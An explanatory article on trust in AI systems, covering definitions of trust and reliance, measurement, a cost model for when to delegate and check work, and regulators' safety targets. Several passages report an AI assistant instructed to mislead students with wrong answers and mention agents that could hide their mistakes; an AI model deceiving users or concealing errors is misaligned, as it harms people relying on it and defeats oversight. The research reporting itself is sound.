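# How much to trust AI: setting the level a use needs, reaching it, and watching the consequences

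## What does it mean to trust an AI system?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system when the outcome is uncertain and a failure would cause harm. Psychologists, engineers, philosophers and regulators all write about it, in overlapping but different terms. Research on the subject grew out of studies of autopilots and factory controllers, and now covers chatbots, diagnostic software, self-driving cars and programs that carry out long tasks unsupervised. People can trust a machine too much as well as too little, although public discussion often treats trust as a good thing in short supply. Too much trust can lead to harm, and too little can mean losing the help of a system that deserved more.

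### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Suppose a doctor reads chest X-rays with the help of a program that marks suspected tumours. The program's *trustworthiness* consists of the properties that justify depending on it, such as how many of the real tumours it finds, how often it marks healthy tissue, and whether it still works on patients from another hospital. These properties don't depend on what anyone thinks of the program. The doctor's *trust* is her willingness to depend on it. Her *reliance* is what she does, such as changing her reading when the program disagrees, or no longer looking closely at scans where it marks nothing.

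Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can easily differ. Suppose the program is excellent, but the doctor thinks little of all such software because an earlier product embarrassed her. Her trust is low even though the program's trustworthiness is high. If the hospital requires her to order a follow-up scan for every mark the program makes, her reliance is high too, against her own judgement. Suppose instead that the program misses many tumours on the hospital's older scanners, but a colleague trusts it because a sales demonstration impressed him. He never opens it because it takes four minutes to load, so for now nobody is harmed. If a faster computer led him to start using it, his patients would be in danger, though neither his opinion nor the program would have changed.

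Most researchers start from a definition of trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as one person's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". That person expects the other to do something that matters to them, and is willing to depend on it whether or not they can monitor or control the other. Something must be at stake, and trust is the willingness to take the risk rather than the act of taking it. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, because she then runs no risk. A doctor who uses AI to read scans is in much the same position if a second specialist rereads every scan.

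Mayer and colleagues confined their definition to a party that seems to act "with volition", which leaves it unclear whether software qualifies. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) dropped this condition and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a machine. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, and that attitude shapes their intention to use it, but they act on the intention only if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

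Even specialists confuse definitions of trust. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) credit Lee and See with defining trust in terms of willingness to be vulnerable, which is Mayer's wording. The error matters little in that paper, but this kind of confusion is one reason why two findings about "trust" can concern different things.

### Competence and honesty

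Mayer and colleagues named three grounds for judging a person trustworthy: ability, benevolence (they wish us well) and integrity (they keep to principles we accept). Lee and See adapted these for machines. Ability became performance, or what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity became process, or whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence became purpose, or whether people are using the machine for what its designers intended.

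*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, favours a simpler split. *Performance trust* is the expectation that a system will do a task competently. *Moral trust* is the expectation that it will act honestly and within the limits set for it. Honesty was hardly an issue with early algorithms, which did one narrow thing, but it is a constant issue with chatbots that state falsehoods in fluent prose. A system can deserve one kind of trust without the other, since it may be highly capable but deceptive, or well-behaved but unreliable.

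How much performance and morality matter depends on the job. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint covering 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps, and morality was for autonomous killer drones. For the X-ray program, performance is nearly all that matters. If the hospital gave an AI agent access to its patient records and email, performance would not be enough, because an agent that books appointments perfectly could still hide a mistake.

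Users find it hard to tell which kind of trust has failed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss science and probability questions with an AI assistant. For one group, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the wrong answer four times in a row. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation and noticed that the assistant was usually wrong, but they could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated "made errors" 5.7 and "intentionally instructed to mislead" 5.9, although only the second was true. The difference matters in practice because a doctor whose program makes errors can look for the kinds of scan on which it fails. If the program were concealing things, she could predict much less from its past mistakes.

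### Matching trust to the system

Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities *calibration*. (The word also describes a system's own confidence. A well-calibrated program is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% certainty.) Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and it leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Trust that falls short of capability leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and the mills risked losing the benefit.

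Trust can look right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See therefore add *resolution*, how much trust changes with real differences in capability, and *specificity*, whether trust applies to particular functions and moments. A doctor whose trust has good specificity trusts the program on large tumours, doubts it on small ones, and reconsiders after a software update.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are the corresponding errors in behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, judged case by case. This works well for scoring an experiment but is too harsh as a standard for conduct, because nobody knows in advance which advice is wrong. Suppose the doctor alone reads 90 scans in 100 correctly and the program reads 95. If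 she always adopts its reading, the definition counts five instances of over-reliance, even though she would have made ten errors on her own. Whether she relies on it too much depends on whether she could have done better than follow it every time. If the five errors cluster on scans from the old machine, she should check those scans. If neither the scan nor her own confidence hints at when the program is wrong, overriding it will on average add errors.

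*Appropriate reliance* means using an AI output when that gives the better expected result, and rejecting or checking it otherwise. Over-reliance is depending on a system more than its performance on the task justifies, and under-reliance is depending on it less than that performance justifies.

The words "on the task" matter because trust in a system for one task may not extend to another. Mayer and colleagues observed that a person trusted with technical analysis may not be the one to send to an important customer. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) makes the same point about a medical decision tool, which its users may trust for medical but not legal advice. The setting also matters, since a program that does well on one hospital's scanners may do badly on another's. Everett and colleagues therefore want to replace the question "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which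 AI to do what?" People seem to make such distinctions, since respondents in one global poll trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI.

### Is a machine something one can trust?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting an AI system at all. They distinguish trusting a friend from merely relying on an object, such as a chair or a brake. On this view, trust presupposes that the other party has good will towards the person who trusts, or at least responds to norms and commitments. A friend who fails to turn up may therefore have betrayed the person waiting, whereas a bus that fails to turn up has only let them down.

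Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests AI against three accounts of trust. AI satisfies the rational account, which treats trust as a calculation about what the other party will do, but Ryan holds that this account describes mere reliance. AI fails the affective account, which requires emotive states, and the normative account, which requires a party that can bear responsibility for its actions. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, an article for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, similarly argues that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, so fears for the trust between patients and their doctors have some merit. *Keep Trusting* recounts that Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guidelines' guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". Ryan also worries that calling a machine trustworthy diverts responsibility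 from the people who build and use it.

Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something to trust, whatever philosophers conclude about whether they should. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". This does not refute the philosophers, and Everett and colleagues do not claim that it does. Both sides can be right, because people may trust machines that cannot honour that trust. In that case Ryan's worry about responsibility becomes more serious, because people who see the machine as a party to the relationship may blame it and forget its makers.

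Another reply is that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier, which Duenser and Douglas describe as a "duality of trust". The doctor relies on the program and trusts its manufacturer to have reported the error rates honestly. This fits how people talk about blame. It also explains how someone can use a product every day while distrusting the company behind it, perhaps because their job requires it. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, reviewed roughly 100 sets of guidelines and found that they differed on who or what deserves trust and rarely treated the developer's identity as relevant. They linked "trustworthy" to so many different virtues that she thinks the word risks becoming a buzzword.

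Trust in the developer is not enough, though. Duenser and Douglas grant that systems that learn from data may behave in ways their makers did not foresee. An honest company can therefore sell a program that misleads, so the doctor needs to judge the program as well as the firm. Moral trust, in the sense of an expectation that a system will act honestly and within its limits, concerns only conduct, and the expectation can be correct or mistaken whether or not any good will lies behind that conduct. Much of the dispute is then about the word "trust". The objection still holds in one respect: a machine cannot answer for a failure, so some person or institution must.

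A few writers doubt that trust is the right goal. Reinhardt notes that people often fall back on trust when a situation is too complex to understand, so transparency, which most guidelines recommend for building trust, reduces the need for it. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue that basing the public's relationship with medical AI on trust is at best ineffective.

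### Measuring trust

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) asked, "How much do you trust the AI system?", on a scale from not at all to completely. Longer questionnaires combine many items, which can blur the result. Everett and colleagues point out that one widely used scale counts both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" toward a single score, which mixes performance trust with moral trust. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust scores the two separately, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of AI that flatters its users, used it for that purpose.

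Other methods watch what people do. Researchers record whether participants delegate a task to the system, or whether they revise an answer after seeing the system's. When the answers are numbers, the "weight of advice" expresses the revision as a fraction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the doctor puts the chance of a tumour at 20%, the program puts it at 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the program's estimate, so the weight is 0.75. Economists' trust games offer another measure. In *Humanlike AI Design*, each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to an AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. The researchers used the number of points sent as the measure of trust. Everett and colleagues question such games because an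 AI is unlikely to value money as a person does.

Researchers still measure trust far more often by asking people about it than by observing their behaviour, at least in some fields. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on agents that look uncannily human, counted 46 studies that used self-report alone and seven that observed behaviour. This matters because the two kinds of measure agree only loosely. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, people who reported more trust followed the AI's verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Reported trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the advice. People who reported less trust made more use of the underlying evidence, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

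People may rely on a system more or less than their stated trust in it would suggest. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the risk looks high. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their judgements about equally for both. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found something similar in interviews with students, who complained that AI invented facts and was weak at mathematics but relied on it anyway. They trusted human experts but made less use of them, which the study attributes to social barriers to approaching an expert. Interviews cannot show how common the pattern is, but the explanation is plausible.

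In a study by Jones and colleagues, students who had seen an assistant give four wrong answers in a row still adopted its answer in 61% of final conversations, yet rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. The study's design explains some of this gap. Each student felt unsure about the last question, and by the researchers' estimate about 40% would have switched by chance. The students also gave their ratings at the end, after one more round of feedback. Across the groups, assistants with higher ratings also persuaded more students. The always-accurate assistant scored 4.1 and persuaded 95%, and the half-accurate one scored 3.9 and persuaded 80%. So the ratings put the assistants in the right order, but they would have been a poor guide to how many students would follow the worst one.

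Behaviour alone can also mislead, because a doctor who agrees with her program on 95 scans in 100 may be deferring to it, or both may be right. Raees and Papangelis therefore favour experiments in which people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that researchers can isolate the disagreements. The doctor's *relative AI reliance* is the share of scans on which she switches to the program's answer, out of those that she first misread and the program read correctly. Her *relative self-reliance* is the share on which she keeps her own answer, out of those that she first read correctly and the program misread. A doctor who always defers scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, and one who always ignores the program scores the reverse.

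## How reliable must an AI system be before a task is handed to it?

The reliability a task requires depends on how much harm a failure would do and how much money or effort it would take to do the task another way. A program that drafts an office newsletter can save its user trouble even if it is wrong a third of the time, but being right 97 times in 100 may not make a program safe enough to set drug doses. The *required level* is the lowest reliability at which handing a task to AI beats the alternative. Anyone who can put rough figures on the harm, money and effort involved can calculate it.

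Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for faults, based on how often each would miss a fault or raise a false alarm and how bad those mistakes would be. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, apply similar reasoning to work that a person can hand to AI. In their model, a worker does a task by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking, whichever is best for her.

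### The delegation threshold

Suppose a translator works for a company that makes medical devices. Her labour costs $20 a page, and she translates 98% of pages correctly. An AI system can translate a page for almost nothing. Let p_w be her success rate (0.98), p_a the AI's success rate, C the cost of her labour per page ($20), and V the difference in value between a good page and a bad one. If a good page earns $300 and a bad one loses $200, V is $500.

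Measured from the value of a bad page, translating by hand is worth V × p_w − C on average, and using the AI's page unread is worth V × p_a. Unchecked delegation is therefore better when

p_a > p_w − C/V

Because the AI saves $20, it can be less accurate than the translator by up to C/V. For a page of the staff newsletter, where V is perhaps $50, the AI needs to be right only 58% of the time. The threshold rises to 94% for a sales brochure, where V is $500, and to 97.96% for the instructions to an infusion pump, where V is $50,000.

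The threshold never rises above p_w, however large V becomes. Even if a bad page cost ten million dollars, an AI that matched the translator's 98% would still meet it. Many people would find that too lenient, and for some kinds of harm they would be right, because the formula leaves out some costs.

The human success rate matters as much as the AI's. If the translator were overworked and got only 93 of every 100 brochure pages right, the threshold would drop from 0.94 to 0.89. Someone who compares the AI with a flawless translator will set the threshold too high. Sometimes nobody would translate the page otherwise. With $300 to gain and $200 to lose, the AI then needs to be right only 40% of the time to be worth using.

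### What a check is worth

The translator can also read the AI's page against the original. Suppose this costs c = $5 of her time and catches a share f = 0.6 of the faulty pages, which she then translates by hand. Compared with unchecked delegation, checking adds

(1 − p_a) × f × (V × p_w − C) − c

The AI's page is faulty with probability 1 − p_a, and she notices a fault with probability f. Her replacement takes another $20 of labour and may also be wrong, so it is worth V × p_w − C on average. Checking costs her $5 on every page. On the brochure, checking gains her $9.10 a page if the AI is right 95% of the time, but loses her $2.20 a page at 99%. Checking breaks even when the AI is right about 98.2% of the time.

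Professionals' time records suggest that checking an AI's work costs roughly a quarter as much as doing the work. For *GDPval*, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated that a task cost an average of $361 in expert labour and that reviewing an AI's attempt cost $86. They also modelled an expert who tries the AI once and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. On their averages, this saves money once the AI's attempt is acceptable about 24% of the time (86 ÷ 361). The threshold is this low because the calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every inadequate attempt. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out. Reviewing and redoing use up most of the saving. GPT-5, a 2025 model, was 474 times cheaper than the experts before those costs were included, but only 1.18 times cheaper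 afterwards.

For the translator, the option of checking lowers the level at which the AI becomes worth using. Delegating brochure pages and checking them beats translating by hand once the AI is right 88.5% of the time, whereas unchecked delegation needs 94%. Her best choice changes twice as the AI improves:

| AI's success rate | Translator's best choice | Faulty pages per 1,000 delivered |
|---|---|---|
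| 0.88 | translate by hand | 20 |
| 0.90 | delegate and check | 41 |
| 0.95 | delegate and check | 21 |
| 0.98 | delegate and check | 8 |
| 0.985 | delegate without checking | 15 |
| 0.99 | delegate without checking | 10 |

### Sudden switches, and better AI that makes worse work

Huang and colleagues find the same three regimes when they hold the AI fixed and vary the worker. Good checkers delegate the task and check the result. Poor checkers keep doing the task by hand if they are quick at it, and delegate without checking if they are slow.

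The move from manual work to delegation is abrupt because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates. If delegating one brochure page is worthwhile, so is delegating every page like it. Two translators with almost the same skills may therefore work in completely different ways. The change is probably less abrupt in real offices, and when Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work. Whether checking also stops abruptly depends on the kind of check. The translator's check takes a fixed amount of effort, so she stops checking all at once. If she could choose how closely to read, she might cut back gradually instead, unless a light reading caught almost nothing.

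Each switch in the table makes the finished work worse. When the AI's reliability is just below 0.982, the translator still checks its pages, and about 7 in 1,000 go out with a fault. Just above 0.982, she stops checking, and about 18 in 1,000 do. The AI would have to reach about 0.993 for its unchecked pages to be as good as the checked ones were. Stopping at 0.982 still makes sense for the translator, because the $5 she saves on each page is worth more to her than the extra faults cost her.

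The effect is worse with a careless checker. Suppose a colleague also spends $5 on a check but catches only 10% of faulty pages. Checking is never her best option, so she switches from translating by hand to delegating without checking once the AI is right more than 94% of the time. If the company upgrades from an AI that is right 93% of the time to one that is right 95% of the time, her faulty pages rise from 20 per 1,000 to 50. Training a translator to check better can also increase faulty pages. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a translator who catches half of the faulty pages does better to work by hand, but one who catches 60% does better to delegate and check. If training moves her from 50% to 60%, the faulty pages in her finished work rise from 20 per 1,000 to 41.

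*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a model in which a better AI always raises the joint output of person and machine, provided that the person judges the AI's ability correctly. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Huang and colleagues, because the two papers measure output differently. Qi and Wang count successful projects, which their worker is trying to maximise, whereas Huang and colleagues judge the work by its value to the employer. Even in Qi and Wang's model, using AI can make each project less likely to succeed. If setting up a project takes one unit of time, their equations imply that 68% of projects succeed without AI and only 50% with an AI that is right half the time. The worker stops reviewing and starts more projects, so she completes over 50% more successful ones in the same time, which is good for producing advertising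 slogans but not for a hospital.

Experiments differ on how much accuracy suffers when people with AI help put in less effort. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) found that recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than recruiters with a worse one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) also found that people tried less hard when an AI gave confident verdicts on factual claims, but the effect on accuracy was small. An organisation that upgrades its AI should therefore measure the quality of the finished work again, because the AI's own score doesn't show whether people are checking its work less carefully.

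### When the employer wants a check and the worker does not

A bad brochure page costs the company more than it costs the translator. If she has $500 at stake and the company has $5,000, her threshold for unchecked delegation is 0.94 and the company's is 0.976. When the AI's reliability is 0.99, checking a page loses her $2.20 but gains the company $24.30, even if the company pays for all of her time. Between 0.982 and about 0.998, she has good reason to skip a check that the company wants.

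The amount of money she would need at stake to keep checking rises as the AI improves, from about $870 a page at 99% accuracy to about $8,500 at 99.9%. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem is general. If the only incentive is a fixed payment for each correct answer, the payment needed to keep people checking grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. Other payment schemes may slow this growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, it must still rise without limit as the AI improves.

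Yin and colleagues propose instead that the company plant mistakes in a small share of the AI's pages and pay the translator a bonus for each one she corrects. If one page in twenty contained a planted mistake, a bonus of about $190 would cover the cost of her checking, however rare real mistakes became. The company would pay out less than $6 a page on average. The scheme works only if she cannot tell planted mistakes from real ones and the company already knows the right translation of those pages.

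An employer that can see how carefully people check can pay them directly for checking, and in Huang and colleagues' model this reward shrinks the range of workers for whom AI makes things worse. However, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found in an experiment with people working with AI that bonuses which varied with the situation improved joint performance but added mental load, so people finished fewer tasks.

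An employer may even invest less in an AI's reliability to keep its staff making an effort, as Athey, Bryan and Gans show in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative article about research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, mentions another option, relying on the AI entirely and accepting occasional failures. That is a reasonable second best in the brochure example. With the AI at 99%, going without the check costs the company $24 a page, but going back to manual translation would cost it $70.

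### Filling in the model from radiology records

Huang and colleagues show how an institution could estimate the model's quantities from its own records. They use data on 33 clinicians who read X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and work through one clinician in detail. A reading counts as a success only if it matches the experts' labels on all 14 conditions. On 38 cases, the clinician succeeded 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone succeeded 36.8% of the time. From these rates and the time spent, they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, and conclude that this clinician would do better without the AI.

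Huang and colleagues say that this exercise maps data to parameters and does not test the model. They infer the clinician's stakes by assuming that the clinician checked exactly as hard as the model recommends, so the data could not have contradicted that part of the model. They choose the hospital's stakes themselves. The estimate of how many errors the clinician caught is also fragile, because it depends on the difference between 39.5% and 36.8%, which is a single case out of 38.

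*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the experiment that produced the data, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. A further difficulty, then, is that the model assumes a worker who makes neither mistake.

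### Costs outside the formula

Checkers sometimes "correct" work that was already right. Huang and colleagues' model doesn't account for such false alarms, so they dropped the cases in which a clinician seemed to have overridden a correct AI reading. These made up 4.9% of all cases, more than the 2.7-point gain from which they estimated the clinician's skill at checking. In the brochure example, each false alarm costs the translator $30 on average: $20 for a needless translation and $10 for the chance that her version is wrong. These losses narrow the range of AI reliability in which checking is worthwhile. If she raised a false alarm on 5% of good pages, checked delegation would start to beat manual work at 0.89 instead of 0.885, and checking would stop being worthwhile at about 0.977 instead of 0.982.

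Irreversible harm raises the required level. If the brochure is on a website, a mistake can be corrected in minutes, and V may be no more than the cost of the repair. Once the company has printed the pages and shipped them with a device, V is far larger. The formula can handle this if someone can put a price on the loss and the AI's failures are no worse than the translator's, but they may well be worse. Patwardhan and colleagues report that when experts examined tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they rated roughly 3% of its failures as catastrophic. Suppose that 3% of the AI's bad pages cost $50,000 each and the rest $500, while each of the translator's mistakes costs $500. The threshold for unchecked delegation then rises from 0.94 to 0.985, so the AI must be more accurate than the translator it replaces.

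Average costs are also a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company earns nothing on later pages. If each page carries a one-in-10,000 chance of bankruptcy, the chance over 10,000 pages is 63%. For such losses it makes more sense to cap their probability, as regulators do when they set numerical safety targets.

The calculation leaves out harm to third parties whenever the person deciding doesn't bear it. Suppose a mistake in the brochure could also lead a patient to misuse a device, so that the full stake is $50,000. Counting the patient raises the threshold for unchecked delegation only from the company's 0.976 to 0.9796, since the threshold can't exceed the translator's own success rate. It also prolongs checking, which is worthwhile for the translator until the AI's success rate reaches 0.982, for the company until 0.998, and for everyone together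 until 0.9998. At 0.9998, the AI makes only about a tenth as many errors as at 0.998. Fines and liability reduce the mismatch by moving some of the patient's loss into the company's V.

The formula also treats each page separately, but an AI's errors can come in clusters. A translator who is right 98% of the time makes her mistakes throughout the year. An AI that is right 99% of the time might make ten mistakes in every 1,000 pages, or it might translate everything correctly for months and then, after a software update, get the word for "sterile" wrong on every page. Clustering doesn't change the average cost if ten errors cost ten times as much as one. But if so many errors come at once that the people correcting them can't keep up, each error costs more. If each clustered AI error costs $2,500 and each of the translator's errors costs $500, the threshold rises to 0.988.

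Clusters that people can recognise in advance have the opposite effect. Suppose the AI is right on 99% of ordinary pages but only 69% of pages full of legal terms, which are a fifth of the total. Its average is 93%, just short of the 94% threshold, but the translator would still save $25 on each ordinary page by delegating it without a check. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this kind of sorting. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. Showing those people the AI's predictions barely improved accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

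The last omission is uncertainty about p_a. For a single decision with modest stakes, only the average estimate matters, so an AI that is equally likely to be right 90% or 98% of the time is worth as much as one known to be right 94% of the time. But if the translator can try the AI and stop, uncertainty is a reason to start sooner. Compared with manual work, unchecked delegation costs her $20 a page if the AI is right 90% of the time. If it is right 98% of the time, she gains $20 a page for as long as she has pages to translate, so she could gain far more from a short trial on brochures than she could lose. Checking the AI's work during the trial removes most of the risk, since checked delegation leaves her about $3 a page better off even at 90%. Where failures are irreversible, a trial may be unacceptable. She should then delegate only if the AI's success rate very probably exceeds the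 required level, which means the average estimate must be higher than it would otherwise need to be.

Biased beliefs about an AI's reliability cause more trouble than unbiased uncertainty. Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the AI widens the range of workers who delegate when they shouldn't, while underestimating it reduces both the gains and the losses from AI. In Qi and Wang's model, improving the AI can reduce a worker's output if she overestimates it. For example, a worker who believes an AI is right 39% of the time, when the true figure is 22%, produces slightly more successful projects than she would without AI. If the AI then improves to 29% and she believes it has reached 50%, she stops reviewing its work and produces fewer successful projects than she would without it.

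Experience does not reliably correct such beliefs. Qi and Wang note that people often learn whether an AI was right only when they follow its advice, so those who override it may never discover that it was correct. Correcting the AI's mistakes can also distort a person's judgement. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to review a system that located objects in images. Those who corrected its outlines by hand thought it was less accurate than did those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Both groups thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. A translator who repairs the AI's bad pages all day may likewise underestimate it. A company that wants a sound value for p_a should count errors on a random sample of pages instead of asking her.

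## How do regulators decide how safe is safe enough?

The cost formula for delegating a task suits someone who chooses a risk and bears most of it. Airline passengers, pedestrians and people who live beside a chemical plant do not choose how reliable the machinery around them is, so regulators set the required level. Some regulators set a number and others use a human as the standard, but the European Union's AI Act mostly does neither.

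### One in a billion

The best-known numerical limit comes from aviation. US rules require any failure that would normally destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts this at a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. An aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at about one in 10 million per flight hour for a failure that could kill a few people and one in 100,000 for one that significantly reduces safety margins.

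British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from rough arithmetic for Concorde. They assumed that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave an allowance of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours. The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA adds that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate.

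Besides setting numerical limits on risk, the FAA requires that, with rare exceptions, no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It applies the numerical limits only to hazards that statistics can describe, such as parts wearing out. Nobody can test every state that complex software might enter, so the FAA accepts evidence that the developers followed a disciplined process, which must be stricter where a malfunction would do more harm.

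Industrial plants use a similar scheme. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a standard for electronic safety systems, such as a device that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), usually called IEC 61508, grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the levels for a system that acts only when something goes wrong:

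| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The standard does not specify which level a particular use needs. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the operator of the plant can accept an explosion no more than once in 50,000 years. A safety device must then cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, which calls for SIL 3. Calculations of risk reduction are sensitive to their assumptions. In an example from The 61508 Association, a shut-off system with three sensors and two valves reduced the risk by a factor of 777. The factor fell to 295 when the calculation allowed for more failures with a shared cause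 and for inspections that miss some faults.

Under the IEC's safety standard, no single system may claim to fail less often than once in 100,000 demands, or once in a billion hours of continuous use. The IEC considers these the limits of what complex systems can achieve at present. It also concedes that nobody can generally quantify the probability of faults built into a design, so developers who follow all of the standard's requirements may treat the target failure rate as met. An AI model's errors resemble design faults because they come from what it learned rather than from parts wearing out. A safety integrity level (SIL) for an AI component would therefore mostly describe how carefully people had built it.

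Some researchers want to apply the engineers' attitude to AI agents, though not necessarily their numbers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could otherwise get a good average score.

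### Tolerable risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), starts with how likely the people at risk are to die. The approach goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE recounts that Sir Frank Layfield, in his 1986 report on the inquiry, recommended publishing guidelines on tolerable risk and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

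HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* puts the upper limit at a one-in-1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and one in 10,000 for members of the public when someone else imposes the risk on them. A risk below one in a million per year is broadly acceptable for both groups. In the middle region, a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The risk of dying on Britain's roads, about one in 40,000 each year, would fall in this region.

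HSE thus weighs costs and benefits much as the delegation formula does, but it gives extra weight to safety and does not weigh them at all when a risk is above the upper limit. A factory cannot use its profits to justify exposing its neighbours to a one-in-1,000 risk.

Limits on individual risk are less useful for a product with very many users. If a chatbot with 100 million users gave health advice that killed 50 of them a year, the average user's annual risk would be one in two million, which is broadly acceptable by HSE's standard, but few people would accept the 50 deaths. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents: a single event that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is more than one in 5,000 a year. That would cover an explosion at a refinery, but not 50 unconnected deaths.

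### As safe as which driver?

Because people already drive, regulators can compare self-driving cars with human drivers instead of setting a numerical safety target. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which such vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would otherwise be. In 2025 the government said it expected to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

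A careful and competent driver is much safer than the average one. About 30% of road deaths in the United States involve a drunk driver, though drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles driven. Someone who never drives drunk might therefore be involved in roughly 30% fewer fatal crashes per mile than average. A self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver would reduce deaths overall, but people who never drive drunk would be safer driving themselves.

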